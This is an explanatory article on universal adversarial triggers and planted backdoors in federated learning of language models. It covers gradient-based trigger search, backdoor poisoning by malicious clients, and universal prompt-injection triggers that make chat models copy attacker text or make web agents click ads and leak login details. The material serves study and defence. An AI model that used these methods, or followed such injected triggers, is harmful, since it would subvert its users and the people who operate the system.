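# Universal adversarial triggers in federated learning of language models

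## What are universal triggers and federated learning?

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed sequence of tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads) that pushes the model towards an output an attacker has chosen, whatever input it is added to. In federated learning, many participants train one model together by sharing changes to the model rather than their data. Researchers developed the two subjects separately, but triggers are relevant to federated learning because every participant receives a working copy of the model and contributes to the next version. A dishonest participant can therefore search the copy for a trigger that already works, or try to train a new one into the version that everyone receives.

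### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They had phones in mind. Photographs and typed messages are useful for training, but often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. In their scheme each phone is a client, a server coordinates the work, and the model that the server holds and hands out is the global model. Training proceeds in rounds:

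1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current global model.
2. Each client trains that model for a few passes over its own data, by ordinary gradient descent.
3. The client sends back the difference between the model it now has and the model it received.
4. The server averages the differences, adds the result to the global model and begins the next round.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as

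$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

Here $G^t$ is the global model in round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model of client $i$ after local training, $m$ is the number of clients in the round, $n$ is the total number of clients, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients take part. With $\eta = 1$, the server adds a thousandth of each client's difference from $G^t$ to the global model. With $\eta = n/m = 100$, it adds a tenth, so the old model cancels out and the new one is the average of the ten local models. McMahan and colleagues also weight each client by its share of the training examples.

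The server's method of combining updates is called an aggregation rule. The mean is one such rule, and another is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each weight separately and so reduces the influence of extreme updates.

The size of the federation matters a lot to an attacker. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes training across devices from training across organisations. A typical project on phones draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, so one phone may take part once or never. A group of 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, can also train a model together, with most of them joining every round.

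Clients need not send the whole model. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*, point out that few clients have the resources to train a large language model from scratch, so federated work on such models concentrates on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular use. Sending every weight in every round still requires a lot of data transfer, which a LoRA adapter reduces. For a weight matrix $W$, the client keeps $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product represents the change to $W$, so that an input $x$ gives $Wx + BAx$. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have an inner dimension of 8, the client trains and sends about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A soft prompt changes none of the model's weights. The client learns a handful of vectors that go before the input as if they were extra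 words, and the server averages those vectors. With either method, the client usually still holds the full model because it needs the model to compute its training gradients.

Fully decentralised learning, which Avent and colleagues distinguish from federated learning, has no server. Each client trains locally and then averages its weights with those of a few neighbours. No global model exists at any given moment, although a well-designed process brings the local models into agreement over time. A defender also has no central point at which to inspect all the updates or change the aggregation rule, so a defence that runs on the server cannot be used unchanged.

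### From one input to any input

In an input-specific attack, the attacker computes a change for one input. If a model labels film reviews positive or negative, for example, the attacker might take a review that calls a film "as surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph" and compute a change that makes the model label it negative. The same change may not work on the next review, so the attacker has to start again.

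Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for words that would work on all the reviews. They attacked a small recurrent network that they had trained centrally on a standard set of film reviews. The words "zoning tapping fiennes" have no evident bearing on whether a film is good, but adding them to the start of positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

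The difference shows in what the attacker optimises. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $s$ for the added tokens and $y^*$ for the label that the attacker wants. In the input-specific case the attacker needs $f(s, x) = y^*$ for one given $x$. In the universal case the attacker gathers many inputs of the relevant kind, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and looks for the single $s$ that makes this average as small as possible:

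$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(y^*, f(s, x_j)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the model's prediction moves towards $y^*$. The formula optimizes the average loss across inputs, so the trigger can still fail on some of them. In the film example, almost three in ten positive reviews kept their label. The trigger is called "universal" because the attacker uses the same tokens for every input, whether or not they work on it.

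Universal triggers are practical because an attacker can pass them on to people who know nothing about the model. Wallace and colleagues needed white-box access to search for theirs, meaning they knew the model's weights and used them to compute gradients. Once they had the three words, anyone who could submit text to the model could use them.

### Found and planted triggers

The film-review model's three words are a found trigger, because nobody had tampered with the model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives an example that looks much the same from outside, in which adding the token "tq" to a text makes a sentiment model answer "negative". Here, however, the attacker had trained the model to respond to "tq", so the token is a planted trigger, or backdoor.

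An attacker alters a model's training to plant a trigger, but not to find one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the difference geometrically: adversarial examples exploit a model's existing boundaries between classes, while a backdoor attack moves those boundaries.

To find a trigger, an attacker needs the weights of the model, or of another model similar enough for the trigger to carry over, but doesn't need to influence training. To plant one, the attacker must influence training, which in federated learning means controlling at least one client. In both cases, someone must then get the trigger's tokens into an input, unless a planted backdoor responds to phrases that ordinary users type anyway. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted such backdoors, which require no further action from the attacker.

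Found and planted triggers can look alike to a user, because both produce wrong outputs only when a triggered input arrives. A found trigger exploits a weakness left by honest training and does no harm until the attacker finds it. A planted trigger is in the weights from the round in which the attacker succeeds, possibly long before anyone uses it, and the model behaves normally on other inputs. According to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), a lone malicious client's backdoor can gradually disappear as later rounds overwrite it, which gives attackers a reason to work in groups and keep submitting poisoned updates.

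Some attacks both search for a trigger and train the model on it. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a gradient search to pick trigger words that suit a particular pre-trained language model, and trains the model to respond to them. In a federated version described in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), malicious clients first optimise a trigger's shape, size and placement against the model, then poison their local data with it. In another, A3FL, which *FedBAP* (2025) uses as a baseline, the attacker keeps adjusting the trigger as the global model changes, so that it survives even if the model actively unlearns it.

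By the three questions, all of these are planted triggers, because the attacker needed access to the training, altered it, and left the result in the weights. The search only made the planting easier. But a trigger optimised against the current model may already have some effect before any poisoned training. Only a test on the untouched model can show how much of the final success is due to planting.

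### Measuring success

The experiments repeatedly measure attack success rate and clean accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A found trigger cannot change clean accuracy because the attacker has not modified the model. With a planted trigger, a drop in clean accuracy is one of the few signs an operator might notice.

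Researchers measure success in different ways. In the film example, the model labelled 70.9% of the positive reviews negative with the trigger, but it had mislabelled 13.8% of them without it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, exclude such existing errors by counting only inputs that the model had labelled correctly without a trigger. They count any wrong label as a success, not just a chosen one.

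Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger on the same language model, RoBERTa-large, which they fine-tuned centrally on six text classification tasks with few labelled examples. Planted triggers succeeded 99.5% of the time on average, and found triggers 49.9%. Accuracy on text without triggers did little to reveal the backdoor. On the detection of fake reviews, it was 83.8% for the model with the backdoor and 85.9% for the clean one. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any one of three found triggers (or of six planted ones) changed the answer, so the success rate for a single found trigger would be lower. Random five-word phrases, counted in the same way, averaged about 18%.

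The comparison bears on an argument by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that a backdoor is strictly weaker than an adversarial example if it requires the attacker to alter the input at test time, because the attacker must interfere with both training and the input to get what a test-time attack achieves alone. They were writing about pixel patterns in images, and about changes that an attacker can tailor to each image. When the attacker must use the same tokens for every text, interfering with training seems to make the attack much more reliable.

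### Who can attack

Avent and colleagues sort attackers by the point at which they enter the system. For triggers, three positions matter.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The global model in every round it joins, and its own data | Its data, its local training and the update it sends |
| Server | Every version of the global model, and the clients' updates unless encryption hides them | The choice of clients, the aggregation rule and the global model itself |
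| Outsider | The answers of the finished model, or its weights if the model runs on a device the outsider fully controls | Only the inputs |

A malicious client can do more than the table shows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that it can train however it likes, edit the resulting weights before sending them, and change its approach from round to round. It cannot change the aggregation rule or how honest clients train. Its copy of the model may also be out of date. A phone that took part once has only the weights from that round, even though the global model has since changed. A hospital that joins every round always has a current copy.

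A malicious server has more power than a malicious client, but Avent and colleagues leave it aside when they discuss attacks on a model's behaviour, because a corrupt operator poses much the same problem in an ordinary data centre. Federated learning adds the client as a potential attacker. Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects honest clients' data, but it also partly shields a malicious client, because the server cannot pick out a suspicious update.

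Joining the federation lets an attacker who wants to plant a trigger influence the model's weights, which an outsider cannot do. An attacker who only wants to find a trigger gains access to the weights by joining, but an outsider might also get them later from a deployed copy. A client that only searches for triggers can train honestly in every round, in which case its updates contain nothing for a defence to detect.

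### An ambiguous word

Xu and colleagues use "trigger" for both kinds, with a qualifier for each. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) uses "trigger pattern" only for the planted kind, a mark that a malicious client adds to a small part of its training data, where it also swaps the labels. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase "defence against triggers" which kinds the defence covers.

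One family of defences can also mistake natural triggers for planted ones. Trigger inversion, which *BEAGLE* (2023) describes as background, tests a suspect model by searching for a small universal change to the input that flips the model's answers. The same search can find a trigger in a clean model. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem in image classifiers. A small patch resembling the eye and beak of a junco, a kind of bird, caused one clean model to misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. In one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural weaknesses that were hard to distinguish from planted triggers.

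Liu and colleagues treat these cases as false alarms, and their filter removes 78% to 100% of those that a leading scanner raises. Filtering them out makes sense for detecting whether somebody tampered with the model. But it doesn't protect against attackers with a copy of the weights, because a natural weakness of this sort may be as useful to them as a planted one.

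## How is a trigger found that works on any input?

Wallace and colleagues search for a trigger much as one trains a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the added words change. They look for the token sequence that minimises the average loss from the previous section, written $\mathcal{L}$ below. The attacker can compute that average only over a sample of inputs, so the trigger is useful only if it also works outside the sample. Wallace and colleagues searched with one part of each dataset and measured success on another.

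Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts the way they could change the brightness of a pixel. Trying every combination is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word triggers. The search instead uses embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. The loss varies smoothly with those numbers, so the attacker can use its gradient to identify which words are worth trying.

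### The search, step by step

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a neutral word, such as "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of inputs. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding, and average it over the batch.
3. For each position in the trigger, use the gradient to score every token in the vocabulary, and keep the best few as candidates.
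4. Run the model with those candidates and keep the ones that give the lowest actual loss on the batch.
5. Take the next batch and repeat until the trigger stops changing.

The score in step 3 comes from a first-order Taylor approximation. If $e$ is the current embedding at some position and $e'$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then

$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

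The term $\mathcal{L}(e)$ is the same for every replacement, so the attacker only has to find the token that makes $(e' - e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. That takes one dot product per token. For the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than running the model once.

To illustrate the averaging, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current token is at (0, 0), and the batch contains two reviews, A and B. The gradient is (3, −2) for A and (−1, −2) for B, so the average is (1, −2). A candidate at (−1, 1) then scores (−1)(1) + (1)(−2) = −3.

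| Candidate | Score on A alone | Score on B alone | Score with the average gradient | Actual change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −5 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| (2, −1) | 8 | 0 | 4 | +13 |

The search tries (−1, 1) first because it has the lowest average score. An attacker who cared only about review B would pick (1, 1), which looks best on B but slightly harmful on A. The scoring formula builds on HotFlip, an earlier gradient method for swapping tokens. Averaging the gradient over a batch makes the search favour tokens that help on many inputs.

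The scores are only predictions, however, because a gradient describes the loss very close to the current embedding, and swapping one word for another moves further than that. The last column of the table assumes that moving to a point $(u, v)$ actually changes the average loss by $u - 2v + (u - v)^2$. This function has the same gradient, (1, −2), at the starting point, but it also curves. As a result, the candidate with the best score raises the loss by 1, while (1, 1) lowers it by 1. Step 4 therefore needs a forward pass, which runs the model on the triggered inputs, before the search accepts a replacement.

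The best word for one position in a trigger may also depend on the word in the next, so beam search keeps several partial triggers. With a beam of five, the search might test 20 candidate words in the first position and keep the best five. It then extends each of the five with 20 candidates for the second position and keeps the best five of the 100 combinations. Wallace and colleagues found that a beam wider than one made little or no difference when they attacked classifiers, but helped a lot with question answering. Testing more candidates per position greatly improved the attack on film reviews. Restarting from different random triggers led to similar final losses, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

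### Results on classifiers

This search, with 20 candidates per position, found the three-word trigger from the previous section, which cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues excluded words on a published list of sentiment terms, because putting "awful" in front of a review might change its meaning. On negative reviews, the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

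Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice. On positive reviews, one word cut accuracy to 46% and ten cut it to 13%. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Five tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%.

The strongest results came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). When Wallace and colleagues put the single word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. Some of this may be reasonable, since a person could also read "nobody" before a sentence as a denial. That explanation is less plausible for "championship", which led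 the same model to label 98.4% of entailment examples neutral.

The SNLI attack used two models of different design, ESIM and DA. At each step, the search averaged their gradients and used the average to score the words in the vocabulary. As with averaging over reviews, a word that exploits a quirk of one model gets a weaker average score than a word that works on both. Wallace and colleagues then tested the triggers on a third model that they had left out of the search. The trigger "nobody" cut that model's accuracy on entailment examples from 90.88% to 0.50%.

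That third model had the same architecture and training data as DA but different word embeddings. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence that triggers carry over between architectures. It searched for triggers on ESIM alone and tested them on DA. The trigger "Nobody" again reduced both models' accuracy on entailment examples to less than 1%. But both models had learned from the same dataset.

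### From labels to answers and free text

The same search works on other tasks if the attacker changes the loss. In SQuAD, a reading test, the model answers a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues picked a false answer, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", then searched for words to put around it. Adding only "new york" to the front of the paragraph made the model choose it 16.9% of the time. Adding the surrounding trigger words as well raised this to 46.7%. When they replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and kept the other words, the attack succeeded 49.2% of the time.

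Wallace and colleagues also used SQuAD to test whether a trigger transfers better when the search uses two copies of a model, trained from different random starting points, instead of one. For "where" questions, the two-copy trigger succeeded 30.7% of the time on an unseen model with different embeddings, compared with 5.9% for the single-copy trigger. On the model under attack, it succeeded 42.9% of the time, slightly less often than the single-copy trigger. But for "when" questions, using two copies reduced success on the same unseen model from 31.4% to 24.8%, so the method does not reliably improve transfer.

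Because free text has no single correct label to flip, Wallace and colleagues chose a set of target texts for GPT-2, an early language model, and searched for a trigger that made similar text more likely. Thirty hand-written racist statements were enough as targets, and the search needed no sample user inputs. With the resulting six tokens as a prompt, 63 of 100 samples from the 117-million-parameter model contained explicitly racist statements, as did 58 of 100 from the 345-million-parameter version with the same prompt.

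### Triggers that read like English

A phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot because its words are rare. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that they occur 14 times each on average in the film-review data, while the words of ordinary reviews average 6,700. They looked for triggers that read more like normal writing, which filters for odd text would be less likely to catch.

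Song and colleagues searched over the input to a text generator instead of over words. The generator, trained on a large collection of English sentences, turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. They put the phrase in front of a set of reviews, computed the classifier's loss, and traced the gradient back through the generator to the random numbers. They adjusted the numbers to make the classifier do worse, but limited how far the numbers could move from their starting point to keep the phrases close to normal English. After 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, they ranked the phrases by a combination of attack strength and the probability GPT-2 assigned to the wording.

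One resulting trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. An eight-word trigger from the method of Wallace and colleagues cut it to 15.5%, so the more fluent trigger was somewhat less effective. The difference was small on SNLI, where both methods reduced accuracy on entailment examples to zero.

Song and colleagues also asked people to judge the texts. When raters compared the two kinds of trigger on their own, they chose the fluent one as more natural in 78% of cases. When they judged single texts, they called the fluent attacks natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the older kind and 83% for genuine text. The fluent triggers are therefore harder to notice, but people can still often notice them. The raters judged only whether the text seemed natural, not whether a review that opens with an accident still seemed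 positive. A trigger that changes a reader's opinion of the review is less clearly an attack.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has a much worse version of that problem. It keeps the original word search but adds a filter for common grammatical patterns and a penalty for phrases that GPT-2 finds improbable. It reports accuracy on positive reviews as low as 4%. But one of its triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which may well change a human reader's judgment of the review too. In the same experiment, the words "bad bad bad", which require no search, cut accuracy from 91% to 38%. The results show that the grammar filter can work, but they provide little evidence about hidden weaknesses in the model.

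### Searching without data

The searches for classifier triggers described so far all needed example inputs, such as real film reviews. Singla and colleagues removed that requirement by using the model to generate the inputs. They started with a string such as "the the the" and replaced its words, using the same first-order formula, to maximize the model's confidence that the text belonged to a given class. They call the result a class impression. One impression for positive reviews included words like "captivated", "artistry" and "passion". They then used a few hundred impressions in place of real examples in the ordinary trigger search.

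On film reviews, the trigger found without data cut accuracy on the positive class from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as with the trigger found with data. However, both triggers contain "useless", even though Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary. The SNLI results are more convincing. The search without data again found "nobody", but also found words that are not negations, such as "mars". Each of these words left ESIM with less than 1% accuracy on entailment examples.

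The attack was weaker on ALBERT, a transformer used to classify whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best three-word triggers cut accuracy on paraphrases from 95% to 45%, and on non-paraphrases from 80.9% to 61.6%. The class impressions for this task were strings of unrelated words, which may be poor substitutes for real sentence pairs.

### Many contexts on large language models

Applications that use a large language model usually surround the input with instructions, documents and formatting that the attacker may never see. A universal trigger has to work in all of these contexts, so researchers now average the loss over many of them instead of over many film reviews.

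Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, went further and looked for a trigger that would also work for any output. They place the text that the attacker wants the model to produce between two fixed strings, $s_1$ and $s_2$. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the text before and after the insertion in example $j$, and $y_j$ is the wanted output, the search minimises

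$$\sum_{j} -\frac{1}{|y_j|}\log p\big(y_j \mid a_j, s_1, y_j, s_2, b_j\big)$$

where $|y_j|$ is the number of tokens in the output. The film-review attack used one target $y^*$ for every input. Here the target changes with each example, so the two strings have to make the model copy whatever lies between them. The SQuAD trigger that worked for both "new york" and "los angeles" was an early sign that this was possible.

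Liang and colleagues built 5,000 training examples from ordinary requests by inserting the attack at a random point in each request. They searched with a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm from 2023 that scores replacement tokens with the same first-order formula. GCG picks positions at random instead of working through the trigger from left to right, as Wallace and colleagues did. It tries well-scoring replacements at those positions and measures the real loss before keeping any. Their version changed several positions at a time and carried several of the best triggers forward.

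On new requests, their trigger made Qwen-2 7B produce exactly the attacker's text 67.8% of the time, and a separate trigger did the same for Llama-3.1 8B 54.1% of the time. Both models are open-weight chat models from 2024. A handwritten instruction to ignore everything else and output the attacker's text succeeded about 12% of the time on each model. The attack worked in a wide range of positions, and its success rate was about ten percentage points higher near the end of the user's text.

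Neither a model's size nor its version reliably predicted how well a trigger would transfer to it. The Qwen-2 7B trigger gave 44.2% exact matches on Qwen-2.5 14B but only 12.9% on Qwen-2 72B. The Llama-3.1 8B trigger reached 41.4% on the much larger Llama-3 70B but only 13.3% on Llama-3.2 3B, hardly better than the 11.0% for the handwritten instruction.

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested universal triggers on a program that browses the web for its user. The program converted each page to text and used Llama-3.1 8B to choose its next action. For each of five websites, they hid a trigger in the page and optimised it over 25 user requests to make the model choose one particular action, such as clicking on an advertisement. They then tried 200 requests per site, and the triggers succeeded at least 83% of the time on each.

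A trigger for a whole group of websites was less reliable. Johnson and colleagues optimised one on eight login pages, a small sample for a trigger meant to work on every login page, to make the program send the user's login details to an attacker. On 11 other login pages, it leaked a username or password six times and both three times. The triggers for single websites also failed on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, which they weren't optimised for. Even on the intended model, a trigger was more likely to fail when the user's request had one obvious correct action, because the model already gave that action a high probability.

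These searches all require white-box access, which a participant in federated training usually has. *FlipJev* (2026) tests a search that needs only the model's answers to judge candidate suffixes. It targets models that return a decision of a fixed type, such as true or false. Trying up to 5,000 candidates per dataset, the search found one suffix for each of nine datasets. These suffixes changed the decision on 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

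A universal trigger is not always a weaker attack in practice than triggers tailored to each input. On one of the nine datasets, DBpedia, the universal suffix changed 63% of decisions on new documents, while separate searches for each document succeeded on 5% of their targets. The best suffix for a document should do at least as well as a shared one, but a search with a limited budget may never find it. A universal search can use its whole budget on a single suffix.

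### Why one trigger works on so many inputs

In the example with reviews A and B, a universal replacement existed because one candidate lowered the predicted loss on both. *SEAL* (2026), which attacks language models that use external tools, turns this into a general condition. Its method first finds a separate trigger for each context. It then builds a shared trigger position by position, choosing from the separate triggers' tokens the one that works best across all contexts. Sharing a token weakens the attack somewhat, and *SEAL* bounds how much. The bound is tighter when the gradients in different contexts are similar and the shared token lies close to the tokens it replaces. This analysis explains when a search can succeed, but not why gradients from unrelated texts should agree.

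Wallace and colleagues trace the agreement on SNLI to the training data. Certain words occur mostly with one label, and a model can learn to rely on them instead of comparing the two sentences. They measured this with pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log\frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 0.33% of hypotheses would both contain it and be contradictions. If the true figure is 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. In SNLI, "nobody" has a higher PMI with contradiction than any other word. Most of the other trigger words also rank near the top for the label they make the model predict, although a few, such as "conspicuous", do not.

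Stronger evidence for this explanation is that words with a high PMI for contradiction work as triggers without any search. When Wallace and colleagues put one such word, "tv", before the hypothesis, DA's accuracy on entailment examples fell to 1.45%. The explanation also accounts for why triggers could hardly change contradictions into entailments, lowering the three models' accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap, because it is the same for every premise.

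Singla and colleagues found similar evidence from inside the model. The words in their class impressions also had high PMI with the corresponding class. Adding these words to real SNLI examples of another class reduced accuracy from 91% to under 10% in the strongest cases, but had little effect for some pairs of classes. *Finding the Cheat Code*, a later account by Parekh, one of the *MINIMAL* researchers, puts more weight on the model itself. It describes "choke points" in the model's parameters where a short input can override everything else. The measurements in *MINIMAL* fit the simpler explanation that the parameters record biases already in the data.

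Word associations explain much less on SQuAD, although "because", which often comes just before the answer to a "why" question, does appear in the trigger for such questions. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers at random from words with high PMI, the best one for "where" questions succeeded 19.9% of the time, not much above the 16.9% for the answer alone. A shortcut in how the model processed questions mattered more. When they cut every question down to its first word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time. The model seems to match "where" with text that resembles a place, and the trigger is designed to look like the best match.

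Subhash and colleagues propose a different explanation for text generation. They suggest that a nonsensical trigger lies in the same region of the model's embedding space as the meaningful text the attacker wants, so GPT-2 continues it as though it had read such text. To test this, they took ten groups of sentences, averaged each sentence's representation in the model's last layer, and projected the averages into fewer dimensions. The trigger for racist text lay closest to racist sentences, including ones that were not used in the search for the trigger.

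The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Subhash and colleagues studied three triggers on one small model, and they warn that reducing the number of dimensions can give an incomplete picture. The other two triggers, for conspiracy theories about vaccines and a flat Earth, also lay close to sentences that rejected those theories, and the model sometimes generated such sentences. The similarity in internal state also may not be what makes a trigger work. The search selects tokens that make the target text more likely, and it may well produce that similarity as a side effect.

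Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that suffixes which work on more requests dominate the model's internal processing more strongly. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attack's success. This experiment is more informative than a measurement of distance because it changes the suspected cause. The results describe how a universal suffix acts once it is in the input, and they are compatible with several explanations of where the weakness came from.

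The *FlipJev* suffixes show why no single explanation covers every case. Eight of the nine contain "no" or "false", which resembles the word associations found in SNLI. But variants with different words or word order changed at most 4% of decisions, so the association is not enough by itself. Data bias is the best-supported explanation for classifiers. It predicts that models that learn from the same biased data should share triggers even when their architectures differ, as ESIM and DA did. For large language models, the uneven transfer between Qwen and Llama versions suggests that a trigger depends much more on the particular model.

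## Can a participant find a trigger from the shared model alone?

A client can probably find a trigger for the global model it has just received, because it has everything the searches in the previous section require. The trigger is much less certain to work on the models other people use later. The published experiments on attacks by clients that appear honest changed images or numeric vectors computed from text, so they answer the question only indirectly.

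### Honest training already provides the gradients

To train the global model, a client computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. A trigger search needs the gradient with respect to the token embeddings instead, but the same calculation gives both. Suppose the model's first layer multiplies an embedding $e$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $h = We$, and write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $h$. Then

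$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \delta e^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e} = W^{\top}\delta$$

A client that can compute the first expression has $W$ and $\delta$, so it can also compute the second. It can keep a copy of the model and search it for triggers at its own pace while sending honest updates. Taking the median of client updates or filtering out unusual ones does not prevent this, because the search does not affect the updates the client sends.

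*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter that many users train together. One of them uses their own copy of the filter to write messages that get past everyone else's.

A client can also keep a copy of the model from every round it joins. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023) describes an attack that uses such copies to extract other clients' private text from federated language models. Copies from the rounds in which a victim took part leaked more than the final model alone. The attack involves no trigger, but it shows that old copies can be useful to an attacker.

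Getting the shared model's weights is harder in some products than in the textbook version of federated learning. Li, Gao and Wang (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* that people who help train Google's phone keyboard do so through an app. They would have to break into the app or decrypt its traffic to get the weights. A hospital that runs the training software on its own servers can get them without doing either.

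Hiding the weights from a client doesn't remove all of its advantage over an outsider, because it still has some of the training data. Li and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. A few clients trained honestly, then pooled their data to train a substitute model and used it to compute attacks. With data from 7 to 10 clients, more than 80% of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled the federated model, counting only images that the federated model had labelled correctly before the attack. With one client's data, the figure was 36%. These results depended on standard techniques for training with little data, including starting from a pretrained network. Without those techniques, the figure for one client's data was about 3%.

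Hardware can also restrict a participant's access to the model. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) proposes keeping the model's first layers in a protected area of the client's processor, so that the client cannot trace the gradient all the way back to the input. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, this raised an image classifier's accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 1.2% to 99.2%.

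The method would probably protect a language model less well. Queyrut and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the hidden weights, but if the federation is fine-tuning a public model, the attacker can download the original first layers, and a LoRA adapter leaves those weights unchanged. The protected area is also small, at most 30 MB in some devices, while an embedding table for 50,000 tokens with 768 numbers each takes about 150 MB at four bytes per number. Hiding gradients also does not stop a search that uses only the model's answers, like the one in *FlipJev*.

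### How much an insider gains

Kim and colleagues compared attacks by insiders and outsiders in a federation of 40 clients whose data differed. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA, and a set of news articles labelled real or fake. They trained models in three ways:

- With federated averaging, every client ends up with the same model.
- With local training, each client trains alone on its own data.
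- With FedEM, a form of personalised federated learning, the clients jointly train three component models, and each client combines them in proportions that suit its own data.

The attacker made small changes to each input over ten gradient steps, aiming for any wrong label. Each client attacked all the others with examples computed on its own model. The outsider used a separate model, trained by federated averaging from a different random start. The table gives the share of inputs that the victims labelled correctly.

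| Data | Training | No attack | Insider attack | Outsider attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated averaging | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalised | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CelebA | Federated averaging | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | Personalised | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fake News | Federated averaging | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
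| Fake News | Local | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Fake News | Personalised | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

With federated averaging, insiders reduced accuracy to zero on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the outsider did almost as well, so belonging to the federation added very little. But this outsider was unusually well equipped, since its model was trained by the same method as the victims' model. Li and colleagues found that 99.8% of successful attacks transferred from one federated CIFAR-10 model to another, compared with 72% from a centrally trained model. The insider's advantage was larger on Fake News, where the outsider reduced accuracy only to 0.25.

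Local training is less safe than it looks. On CIFAR-10, insider attacks lowered the local models' accuracy only from 0.38 to 0.33, but these models were already inaccurate without an attack. On Fake News, insiders cut the local models' accuracy from 0.79 to 0.23, even though the clients had shared no weights. A likely reason is that every client used the same language model, BERT, to turn articles into numbers, and trained only a small classifier on the result. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, it matters for federated language models, because their clients usually start from the same pretrained model.

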